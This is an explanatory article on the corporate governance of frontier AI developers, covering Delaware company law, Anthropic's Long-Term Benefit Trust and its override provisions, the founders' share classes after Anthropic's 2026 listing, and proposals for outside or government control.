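# Outside control of frontier AI companies: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, OpenAI's nonprofit, and proposals for government or international control

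## What it means to control an AI company

A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. People who work on AI policy call them frontier developers. Their decisions about what to train, how long to test it and when to release it affect many people who own no part of the companies.

In most companies, people chosen by the owners ultimately make those decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are set up differently. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit business. Some critics want to go further and give governments or an international body the final say, even to the point of nationalisation, in which the state takes over a private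 company's ownership or management. Comparing these arrangements requires some company law, because "control" covers several powers and a body can hold one without the others.

### Stockholders, directors and executives

A US corporation's stockholders elect its board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the business day to day. The details vary by state, and Delaware's rules matter most here because Anthropic is a Delaware company, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

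Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, stockholders elect directors every year. Each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) provides otherwise. The candidates with the most votes win, so someone with 51% of the votes can normally fill every seat.

Open Casebook, a free online law textbook, explains that the board has exclusive authority over the business, so stockholders do not vote on decisions such as a product launch. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, provided enough of them attend. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. Stockholders who want a new chief executive therefore have to replace the directors with ones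 who will make that change. Only fundamental changes, chiefly mergers and charter amendments, need stockholders' approval, according to Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting*.

A company can separate voting power from financial ownership by issuing different classes of shares. Its charter can give one class ten votes a share and another none. It can also let one class elect some of the directors on its own, in which case only that class can remove them without cause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, only one of which is for sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that another class consists of a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

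### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit rather than one's own. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which forbids self-dealing, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Delaware judges generally find a breach of the duty of care only for gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, they will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith.

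Directors of a conventional corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so helps the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026). A board that held back a lucrative AI model purely to protect the public might violate this rule, though it could usually argue that a disaster would also hurt the stockholders.

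The public benefit corporation, or PBC, removes that awkwardness. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines it as a for-profit corporation "intended to produce a public benefit", and its charter must name at least one specific benefit. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

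The same section makes the duty easy to satisfy. A director meets it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that this corporate form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, $2 million buys 0.0002% of the stock, so a listing makes such suits far easier to bring, though no easier to win. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its own rules require it.

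In July 2026, a Delaware court showed how wide that flexibility is. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash and accepted a rescue that allowed two existing lenders to raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. When the board of an ordinary company sells control, the Revlon rule requires it to seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule does not bind PBC directors, because a duty to maximise price is incompatible with a duty to balance. He left open whether some milder extra scrutiny might apply. The stockholders lost their suit, which challenged only the search for a better price and did not allege that the directors ignored the other two interests.

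An AI company's board could rely on that ruling to reject the highest bidder on safety grounds, or to accept a bidder whom safety advocates distrust. PBC law protects the directors' judgment in either case, so it matters who picks them.

### Five powers an outside body can hold

Choosing directors is the broadest power in company law, since the board decides nearly everything else. But the power is indirect, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to whoever elected them, and they can vote in ways their electors dislike.

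A purpose trust is one suitable holder for the shares that carry this power. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Under the Delaware statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the goal need not be charitable, and an "enforcer" goes to court in the beneficiaries' place. The trust's founding document can name the enforcer and give that person the exclusive right to sue. A citizen with only a general interest in the goal normally cannot ask the court to appoint an enforcer. Anthropic's trust takes this form, as its designers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

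A veto lets its holder block particular decisions. The classic example is the golden share, which gives its holder, often a government, a veto over named decisions, such as a foreign takeover, whatever the size of its stake. A contract can grant similar power, and the Delaware Code allows a corporation to make such contracts with stockholders despite the rule that the board manages the company. MPower's lenders obtained both kinds of power: the right to designate seven directors, a majority, and the right to refuse new stock, new debt, mergers, charter changes, the hiring and firing of management, and bankruptcy. A veto covers only the decisions listed in the document that grants it, so a body with a veto over mergers cannot block the release of an AI model unless the document also lists releases.

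The right to inspect a company gives its holder only information. An inspector who finds a danger can warn the executives, tell the public if the terms of access permit it, or alert someone who has a vote. Stockholders already have a limited right to demand corporate records, and the law firm Cooley expects sophisticated minority investors to use it before they sue a public benefit corporation.

Ownership means a claim on the profits, plus whatever votes the shares carry. An investor who holds 60% of the stock in a company with one class of shares can choose the whole board. An investor whose 60% is all in nonvoting shares gets most of the profits but has almost no say in how the company is run. This distinction matters for proposals to give the public a stake in AI companies.

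Governments can also control AI companies through law, without owning shares. A statute or court order binds a company no matter who sits on its board. Fiduciary duty reinforces this, because directors of a Delaware corporation may not cause it to break the law for profit. A law can also bind every developer in a country, while a trust that elects directors at one company has no power over that company's rivals.

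The value of each of these powers depends on who can take it away. A legislature can repeal a law, and a company can let an inspector's contract expire. An owner's percentage shrinks when the company issues new shares to others. The power to elect directors may be subject to an override, which is a vote by others to change or end an outside body's powers without its consent. A body that faces an override has reason to hesitate before annoying the people who could use it.

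### A worked example

Example AI is an invented public benefit corporation with 100 ordinary shares and one special share. The chief executive owns 30 of the ordinary shares and outside investors own the other 70. These shares carry one vote each and the right to all the profits, and their holders elect two of the five directors. A group of trustees holds the special share, which carries no right to profits. The trustees elect the other three directors and can remove them, but vote on nothing else.

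Suppose trustees elect three of an AI company's five directors, and ordinary stockholders elect the other two. The chief executive wants to release a new model in June, but the company's safety staff want three more months of testing. The trustees' three directors outvote the other two and the board decides to wait, even if every ordinary stockholder wants the release. If the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the same three directors can dismiss her.

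That result is less certain than it looks. If the board has left release decisions to the chief executive, it won't vote unless a director insists. One of the three directors chosen by the trustees may also come to agree with her, which would make the vote 3–2 for June. The trustees can replace that director without giving a reason, but if the model is already out, it will be too late.

Now a larger company offers to buy Example AI by merger. The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter requires the board to approve the agreement first, and then a majority of the outstanding voting shares, here 51 of 100, to adopt it. The trustees' directors can therefore keep the merger from reaching a stockholder vote by refusing to approve it. The investors can block it with their 70 votes, but neither side can force a sale. The buyer might bypass the board by buying the ordinary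 shares directly from their holders, but it would then own all of the profits and elect only two of the five directors.

The trustees could also lose control through a merger. A merger agreement can rewrite the charter, and the statute does not require a separate vote by the special share. If one of the trustees' three directors sided with the two elected by stockholders, those three could sell the company and eliminate the special share with the votes of 51 ordinary shares. Stockholders must get at least 20 days' notice of their vote, so the trustees would have time to replace that director, but the new board could back out only if the merger agreement allowed it. Giving the special share its own vote on mergers would let the trustees block such a sale.

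The ordinary stockholders could not abolish the special share without the trustees' consent, because the share is a class of its own. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, a charter amendment needs a board resolution, a majority of the voting stock and, if it would harm the rights of one class, a majority of that class.

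But suppose the charter had said from the start that the special share loses its powers whenever 85 of the 100 ordinary shares vote to end them. Neither the investors, with 70 votes, nor the chief executive, with 30, could do this alone, but she could do it with at least 55 of the investors' 70 votes. The trustees' victory over the June release would then last only as long as she and that many investors did not vote together against them, and they might do so over a profitable launch. If the threshold were 65, the investors could end the special share's powers without her.

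Anthropic's trust has been subject to an override of this general kind since 2023, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe for stockholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's listing documents to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

People without the votes can also undo a decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff.

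### Why anyone wants outsiders involved

Developers who favour outside control tend to start from the conflict between releasing a model early and testing it for longer. Israel told Time that a company gains more the longer it has the best model on the market, but its researchers can be surer that a model is safe the longer they test it before launch. Executives and investors profit personally from the time on the market. Much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives that as his reason for wanting an unusual structure. Competition makes the conflict worse, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is one departing employee's account, but Altman replied that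 the company had "a lot more to do".

Concentrated power is also a worry, and would remain one even if every company tested its models perfectly. If AI systems come to do much of the world's economic, scientific and military work, the people who direct those systems, who may be very few, will hold power that no electorate gave them. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of seven founders at Anthropic can decide how to cast the share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

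Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, argued in The Economist in 2024 that even well-meant self-regulation ends up unenforceable under the pressure of profit. They concluded that governments must take an active role.

Sceptics of outside control first point out that trustees and officials depend heavily on management for information about a model. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. A board chosen by outsiders may therefore decide whether to release a model based on information from the executives who want to release it.

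Incentives are a problem too. A trustee who owns no shares has no financial reason to rush a launch, but also loses no money if the company stagnates. Anthropic warns investors that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Outside control also raises the question of who chooses the outsiders. Anthropic picked its first trustees, and sitting trustees appoint their successors, without a public vote. An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public, but people who mainly fear concentrated power may see a state that controls the most capable AI systems as a larger version of the same problem.

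According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders also believe that the company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. If the founders are right, trustees who often said no to the company would reduce the influence they wanted it to use well, while its competitors would not slow down.

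## How the Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed in 2023

Anthropic planned almost from the start to let outsiders elect directors. In 2021 it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, an early sale of shares to investors. The committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023. Anthropic says that it and its lawyers used that time to look for weaknesses in their draft and for suitable members. It announced the result, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in September 2023.

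The trust addresses a gap in the law of public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh the public's interests but makes them answerable only to stockholders. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harms it imposes on them, but the general public has no contract with it and no leverage. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder whose job is to look after the public's interests alongside the investors'.

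Anthropic's announcement and an article by Morley and colleagues for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, both from 2023, explain how the Trust works. Morley and colleagues were Anthropic's outside counsel, so neither account is independent, and both omit the exact voting rules. Zach Stein-Perlman made some of those rules public in 2024 in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post for AI Lab Watch, after obtaining the company's charter from the State of Delaware. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked through Stein-Perlman's copies, found that the charter's statement of purpose had changed from humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" in the 2021 version to its "long term benefit" in later ones.

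### The Class T stock

When its Series C funding round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The shares let the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors, and carried a financial claim that Morley and colleagues call "very small". Under the 2026 listing documents, the stock has no economic rights.

The stock also carries a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. AI Lab Watch found one example in the charter. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trustees five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total votes. This gives the trustees a chance to question or replace the directors they elected before a deal closes, but not a veto, and five days is not long for five people with other jobs. Stein-Perlman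 would have preferred a 2% trigger, though he admitted that he did not know how much of a burden it would place on the company. Under the 50% trigger, control might shift through a series of smaller sales that never required notice.

A separate agreement let the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic could refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly outweighed the benefit. Morley and colleagues do not say who would settle a dispute over a refusal. That matters because the trustees would want information most when they suspected a problem that management had reason to play down.

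Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, and did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they might make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if testing let a competitor reach the market first.

### How trustees are chosen

The trust has five voting trustees. The first were Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Anthropic announced that its board chose them after a year-long search, but Time reported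 that the company's executives chose them. A Delaware trust institution serves as a sixth, administrative trustee, with only the powers needed to keep the trust under Delaware law.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but the company has no vote. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors choose new directors. The trust used this procedure to appoint Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January 2026.

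The lawyers present the short term as a form of accountability, because the other trustees review each trustee often. It also lets four trustees decline to re-elect a fifth they find difficult, without having to show any fault. Whether this makes the trust more or less independent depends on who the four are. If most trustees are close to management, the annual vote puts pressure on any who are not.

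The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but they are not representatives of the public or of the cause of safety. The trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic strikes the balance the law requires of a PBC's directors. They would fail in that duty if they ignored investors altogether.

### From one director to three

Anthropic's board had five seats when the trust began. The trustees could fill one seat at first, then two, and finally three. The charter tied these steps to time or to the amount of money the company raised. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years regardless.

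The charter set a "Final Phase-In Date" for the step to three directors. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the definition, which set the date as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. The 2027 date fits the promise, since it falls about four years after the Series C round.

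In May 2024 Time, which had reviewed the incorporation documents, reported that Anthropic had already passed its fundraising milestones and that the trust would gain its second seat in July and its third in November. Counting back eight months from November suggests that the board recorded the $6 billion in about March 2024, when Amazon invested a further $2.75 billion. The trustees thus gained the right to choose a majority of the board about two and a half years before the deadline.

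The trustees were slower to use their powers than planned. They were due to elect their first director in September 2023, according to AI Lab Watch, but Anthropic announced the choice of Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, only in May 2024. Once the phase-in was complete, holders of voting common stock would elect one of the two directors not chosen by the trust, and investors with preferred stock would elect the other. Start-ups usually sell preferred stock to venture investors, and Anthropic had created a board seat for those investors in the same funding round as the trust.

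Anthropic said it chose the gradual approach partly because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure before handing over full power. It also argued that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, while a mature one affects society more and so needs stronger checks. Total funds raised is a rough measure of maturity, but it had the advantage that Anthropic could not delay the trustees' majority while continuing to raise billions from investors. A milestone based on the capabilities of its models would have followed the risk more closely, but someone would have had to judge when the company had reached it.

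### Why the designers chose a purpose trust

The designers' accounts and Delaware law suggest why a purpose trust suited the designers better than the obvious alternatives, though they published no comparison of the legal forms they rejected.

A charity must serve purposes that the law recognises as charitable, and a state attorney general can generally take it to court if it doesn't. Anthropic's trust would have been awkward to set up as a charity because its purpose includes the financial interests of stockholders, and earning returns for investors is not a charitable aim. A purpose trust does not have to be charitable. It also leaves no attorney general with power over the trust, which investors may welcome but the public has less reason to.

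All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, which had a nonprofit parent whose directors had no fiduciary duty to increase investors' profits. Anthropic instead kept an ordinary corporate board, which has duties to stockholders and some seats that stockholders fill. It gave disinterested outsiders, the trustees, the power to choose directors but not to run the company. Time reports that investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, in November 2023 whether the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal could happen at Anthropic too, and that he told them it could not. A board chosen mostly by trustees can still dismiss the chief executive, as any Delaware board can, so he was wrong if he meant otherwise. His answer makes more sense as a claim about accountability, because Anthropic's directors must take investors' interests into account and the investors had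 a way to curb the trustees.

The trust separates the choice of directors from the financial interest in an early release. Technology founders often keep control through shares with extra votes, but they usually also own a large part of the company, so this arrangement would have left decisions with some of the people who profit most from releasing early. Anthropic's founders did keep a role in the procedure for changing the trust.

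A purpose trust also needs an enforcer who can sue trustees for neglecting their duties. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough percentage of the equity for long enough. They don't specify the percentage or the period.

AI Lab Watch at first suspected that stockholders could use this clause to subvert the trust. Stein-Perlman later commented that, according to an independent person, such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this. Even on that reading, the clause favors investors, who could sue trustees for disregarding financial returns. Members of the public who thought the trustees too lenient normally could not sue, and would have to rely on a qualifying group of stockholders who shared their concern.

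### The stockholders' override

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. First, the trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Second, they could agree on one with the directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, they would have been negotiating largely with people they had picked. Third, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could use the override.

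Neither 2023 account gives the size of that supermajority. The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024 contains a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders could meet in either of two ways. The simpler way was a vote of all the voting stock together, which required 75% until the first anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date and 85% from then on. The phase-in ended in November 2024, so the higher figure applied from November 2025. The percentages common in summaries of the trust are therefore correct for this vote, but the quoted text is from the charter as it stood in 2024 and is only indirect evidence for 2023.

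Those summaries omit the alternative, in which founders and investors voted in separate groups. Every group had to reach its own threshold:

| Group | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting common stock held by the founders | Majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | At least 75% |

Founders and investors who agreed with each other could therefore meet the threshold with far fewer than 75% or 85% of all votes. The requirement for the Series A investors, who backed the company in 2021, did not rise with the others.

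Neither method counted non-voting preferred stock, so an investor who held only that kind would have no say in an override, even after putting billions into Anthropic. The vote of all the stock also excluded any votes attached to the Class T shares, so the trustees could not use their own stock to block an override. Founders with more than 25% of the remaining votes could have blocked that vote before November 2025, and more than 15% would have been enough afterwards. Stein-Perlman tried to work out how many voting shares each holder had, but concluded that there was not enough public information. He still tentatively came to think that the threshold was "super reasonable", and his view carries some weight because he had doubted the trust.

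An amendment to the trust's rights in the charter also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, or four directors out of five. At first, the four directors whom the trust had not elected could approve one alone. Once the trust had filled two seats, the other directors needed the vote of one trust-elected director, and once it had filled three, they needed two. In one respect, the trustees' position was weakest in the year after November 2024, when they had the right to choose a majority of the board but the lower stockholder threshold still applied.

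Meeting these requirements may not have been enough. Another clause of the charter appeared to forbid Anthropic from taking powers away from the holder of the Class T stock while that stock existed, and the stock would exist until the trust agreed to convert it. Stein-Perlman called this reading "crazy" and set it aside, but it fits Delaware's rule on class votes, since the trustees hold all of the Class T stock.

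*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion from a version of the charter that Anthropic had amended shortly before its listing. That version gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. The writer inferred that the means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, the private contract that governs the trustees.

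If that is right, the charter's 75% and 85% thresholds were only conditions for a change, and stockholders needed the trust agreement to force one. Morley and colleagues write that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company all followed one "harmonized" set of amendment procedures, so the same percentages probably applied in the agreement, though the requirement for four directors may not have. In that case, electing a majority of the board might not have protected the trustees from stockholders who changed the agreement instead of the charter.

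Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that it became public on 26 October 2026, when the company filed its trust and founder agreements with its listing documents. Rijo's list of the exhibits also includes the company's bylaws and an investors' rights agreement. It does not include the earlier voting agreement, which defined which founders' shares counted towards an override, or a separate agreement on the trustees' access to information.

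### Why the designers included an override

Anthropic justified the override by calling the trust an experiment. The company wanted an arrangement that would be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but it also thought that few people get such a novel structure right on the first attempt. As a compromise, it raised the required supermajority over time. The company would have less need for changes as it gained experience, and a mistaken change would do more damage as its technology grew more powerful.

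Morley and colleagues add a different reason for the override, which is that it protects stockholders against the trustees. This explains more of the design than the need for experiment does, because stockholders need an override only when the trustees refuse a change. If everyone could see that a rule was faulty, the trustees could agree to change it, and Anthropic expected most adjustments to happen that way.

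Even then, there are reasonable arguments for an override. Five trustees who choose their own successors could become deadlocked, negligent or captured by a faction, and without an override nobody outside the trust could fix this except through a lawsuit. Investors might also have been reluctant to put billions of dollars into a company whose board majority answered to people they could never remove. Fortune (2026), reporting on an academic paper that favors Anthropic's model over OpenAI's, identifies the investors' ability to end the trust as the key difference between the two.

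The override has a weakness, which is that the published descriptions do not limit it to misconduct, and stockholders would not have had to prove any. They could have used it against trustees who delayed a lucrative model for good reasons, as well as against trustees who had stopped attending meetings.

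## How Anthropic's stock market listing divided control among trust, founders and investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus by the Lebanese news site Libnanews. The trust kept its right to choose most of the board, and seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on almost everything else that stockholders decide.

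The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* first reported the plan to give Anthropic's founders extra votes in September 2026, and noted that the company's leaders had never had them before. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' special class of stock.

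### Five classes of common stock

Anthropic described the structure in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. In this table, "general matters" are questions put to the stockholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Full |
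| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board, with no vote on general matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

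Amazon and Google can own part of Anthropic through Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, which carry votes. The company's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, which Lichtenberg puts at roughly 5% of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic used Class N to keep the fund from voting. Class N holders could still vote in a few cases under Delaware law, such as on a charter amendment that harmed their class in particular.

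Class E has no financial value and expires when Class F does. Mowshowitz writes that employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

The trust held 1,000 Class T shares until 17 September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This did not affect the trust's powers, and the share has no expiry date. But Anthropic qualifies its description of those powers, saying the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz warns that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the rest. The board has seven seats, so losing control of one would cost the trust its majority.

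### How one share carries 50.1% of the votes

The Class F share does not have a fixed number of votes. Suppose that the outstanding Class A shares carry A votes in total. The Class F share then carries F votes, where F makes up 50.1% of the total:

F / (F + A) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, the single Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, that rises to about 12.05 billion. New stock therefore dilutes every Class A holder's vote but never Founder LLC's. More commonly, founders hold shares with ten votes each, and their percentage of the vote falls when the company issues new stock or when they sell their shares.

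The founders will usually cast more than 50.1% of the votes at a stockholder meeting, because Anthropic calculates that percentage from all outstanding shares and many small investors never vote. If holders of 70% of the Class A shares voted, Founder LLC would cast about 59% of the votes.

The founders also own Class A shares. If they hold a fraction f of that class and vote the same way as Founder LLC, their combined voting weight is 0.501 + 0.499f. Financial Express lists the founders' holdings from the amended prospectus, which range from 241.4 million shares for Daniela Amodei to 245.3 million for Dario Amodei and total about 1.70 billion. These figures include some stock options and unvested share awards, and Dario Amodei's also includes shares he votes on other people's behalf.

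The size of the Public Benefit Fund allows a rough estimate of f, the founders' fraction of Class A shares. If the fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, Classes A and N together have about 17 billion shares, and the founders hold about 10% of them. Their fraction of Class A alone must be higher, since it excludes Class N shares. At f = 0.10, the founders' combined voting weight is 55.1%. If a quarter of the company's shares were Class N, f would be about 0.13 and the combined weight about 57%. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus gives its own estimates of the founders' combined votes, which are more reliable than this calculation. The founders can vote their Class A shares differently from the Class F share, so the combined figure is the maximum they would have if they all voted together.

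Founder LLC has 50.1% of the general vote regardless of how much of the company the founders own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut the founders' combined stake from about 10% of the company to about 2% but leave Founder LLC's vote unchanged. Even a bidder who bought every Class A share on the market, as well as the founders' own, could not fill any board seat if Founder LLC opposed the candidate.

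### How the founders decide among themselves

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, regardless of job or shareholding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs at least three of the others to agree with him. Protos points out that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

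Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the seven, according to Libnanews. A group of four can therefore decide most votes but not all.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC generally divides its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, provided there is a quorum. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favoured a shareholder proposal and 40% opposed it, Founder LLC would split its own votes 60–40, and the proposal would pass just as it would without the Class F share. The seven members can deadlock only if at least one abstains or is absent, because otherwise one side has at least four votes. A founder with the deciding vote could therefore abstain and let the Class A holders decide.

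Deadlock would become more likely if one founder left, because six people can divide 3–3. Control would also become more concentrated as the group shrank. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the voting rule as a majority of the continuing founders. On that basis, three votes would be enough in a group of four or five. In a group of three, the smallest that can keep the Class F share indefinitely, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

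### When the founders' control ends

Anthropic tied the end of Class F to the founders' departure, whereas many companies with special founder shares set a date on which the extra votes expire. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company starts a further period of 450 days, after which it takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The two periods total about a year and a half. Some other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

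The founders' special votes could last for decades, since five of the seven founders would have to leave before the votes ended. Mowshowitz expects them to outlast the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. Anyone who thinks the main danger lies in the next few years can therefore treat them as permanent.

Once the Class F shares are gone, Class A shareholders will decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose, while the trust will keep its rights. The board will also become staggered, according to a Reuters report that The Standard published as *Who controls powerful AI?* Directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year.

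Companies once widely used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers. A board of seven would divide into groups of two, two and three, so a buyer who held all the Class A votes would need two annual elections to win a majority, even if the trust no longer existed. Delaware law normally prevents stockholders from speeding this up by removing directors on a staggered board without cause. The buyer could not win a majority through elections while the trust kept its four seats.

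### Who decides each matter

The division of powers matters most when the trust and the founders disagree. This table draws on the prospectus and on Delaware's default rules for mergers and charter amendments, which a company's charter can make stricter.

| Decision | The board's part | The stockholders' part |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven board seats | None | The trust elects and removes these directors |
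| The other three seats | Proposes candidates | Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote and Class A 49.9% |
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority decides | None |
| A merger | A majority must approve it first | A majority of the general vote, which Founder LLC can supply alone |
| A charter change | A majority must propose it | The same, plus a majority of any class whose rights it would harm |
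| Ending the trust's powers | A majority must propose any charter change involved | The trust's consent, or an override |

In early October 2026, before the listing, loops described a board with two directors elected by common stockholders, one by venture investors holding preferred stock, and four by the trust. The Class F share now carries 50.1% of the vote for the three seats the trust doesn't control, so the founders have gained the decisive say over a seat that investors used to fill. The trust's share of the board has stayed the same.

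The trust can influence most decisions only through its four board seats. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. Its directors can do so if they vote together, and the founders' 50.1% does not protect him because stockholders do not vote on the question. However, under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. One of the trust's four seats was vacant at the time, so he could have decided a 3–3 split. If the charter adopted for the listing kept that rule, a single vacancy would be enough to deprive the trust's directors of their majority.

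The trust's directors can block a merger by refusing to approve it, and Founder LLC can block one by voting against it. If both agree to a merger, the public investors cannot stop it even if they all object. One of the trust's four directors might also side with the founders' three, giving them the majority needed to send a merger to a vote that Founder LLC could win alone. Because a merger agreement can rewrite a charter, the trust would then depend on whatever separate protection Class T has.

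The outcome is similar for a charter change. The founders' 50.1% meets the general majority requirement, but the board has to propose the change first. Public investors have a real vote only when an amendment would specifically harm the rights of Class A. Class A then votes separately, and Founder LLC's votes do not count, though the founders' own Class A shares do.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

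The trust holds all Class T shares, so the founders cannot abolish its powers with an ordinary charter amendment. Any override must therefore use terms that the company and the trust accepted in advance, as it did in 2023. Libnanews confirms that Class T has its own conditions for amendment.

Mowshowitz's reading is that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The main evidence for this on the prospectus's cover is Class E, a class of stock Anthropic created for its employees. It pays nothing and carries votes only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. A vote on the trust's powers would fit that description well.

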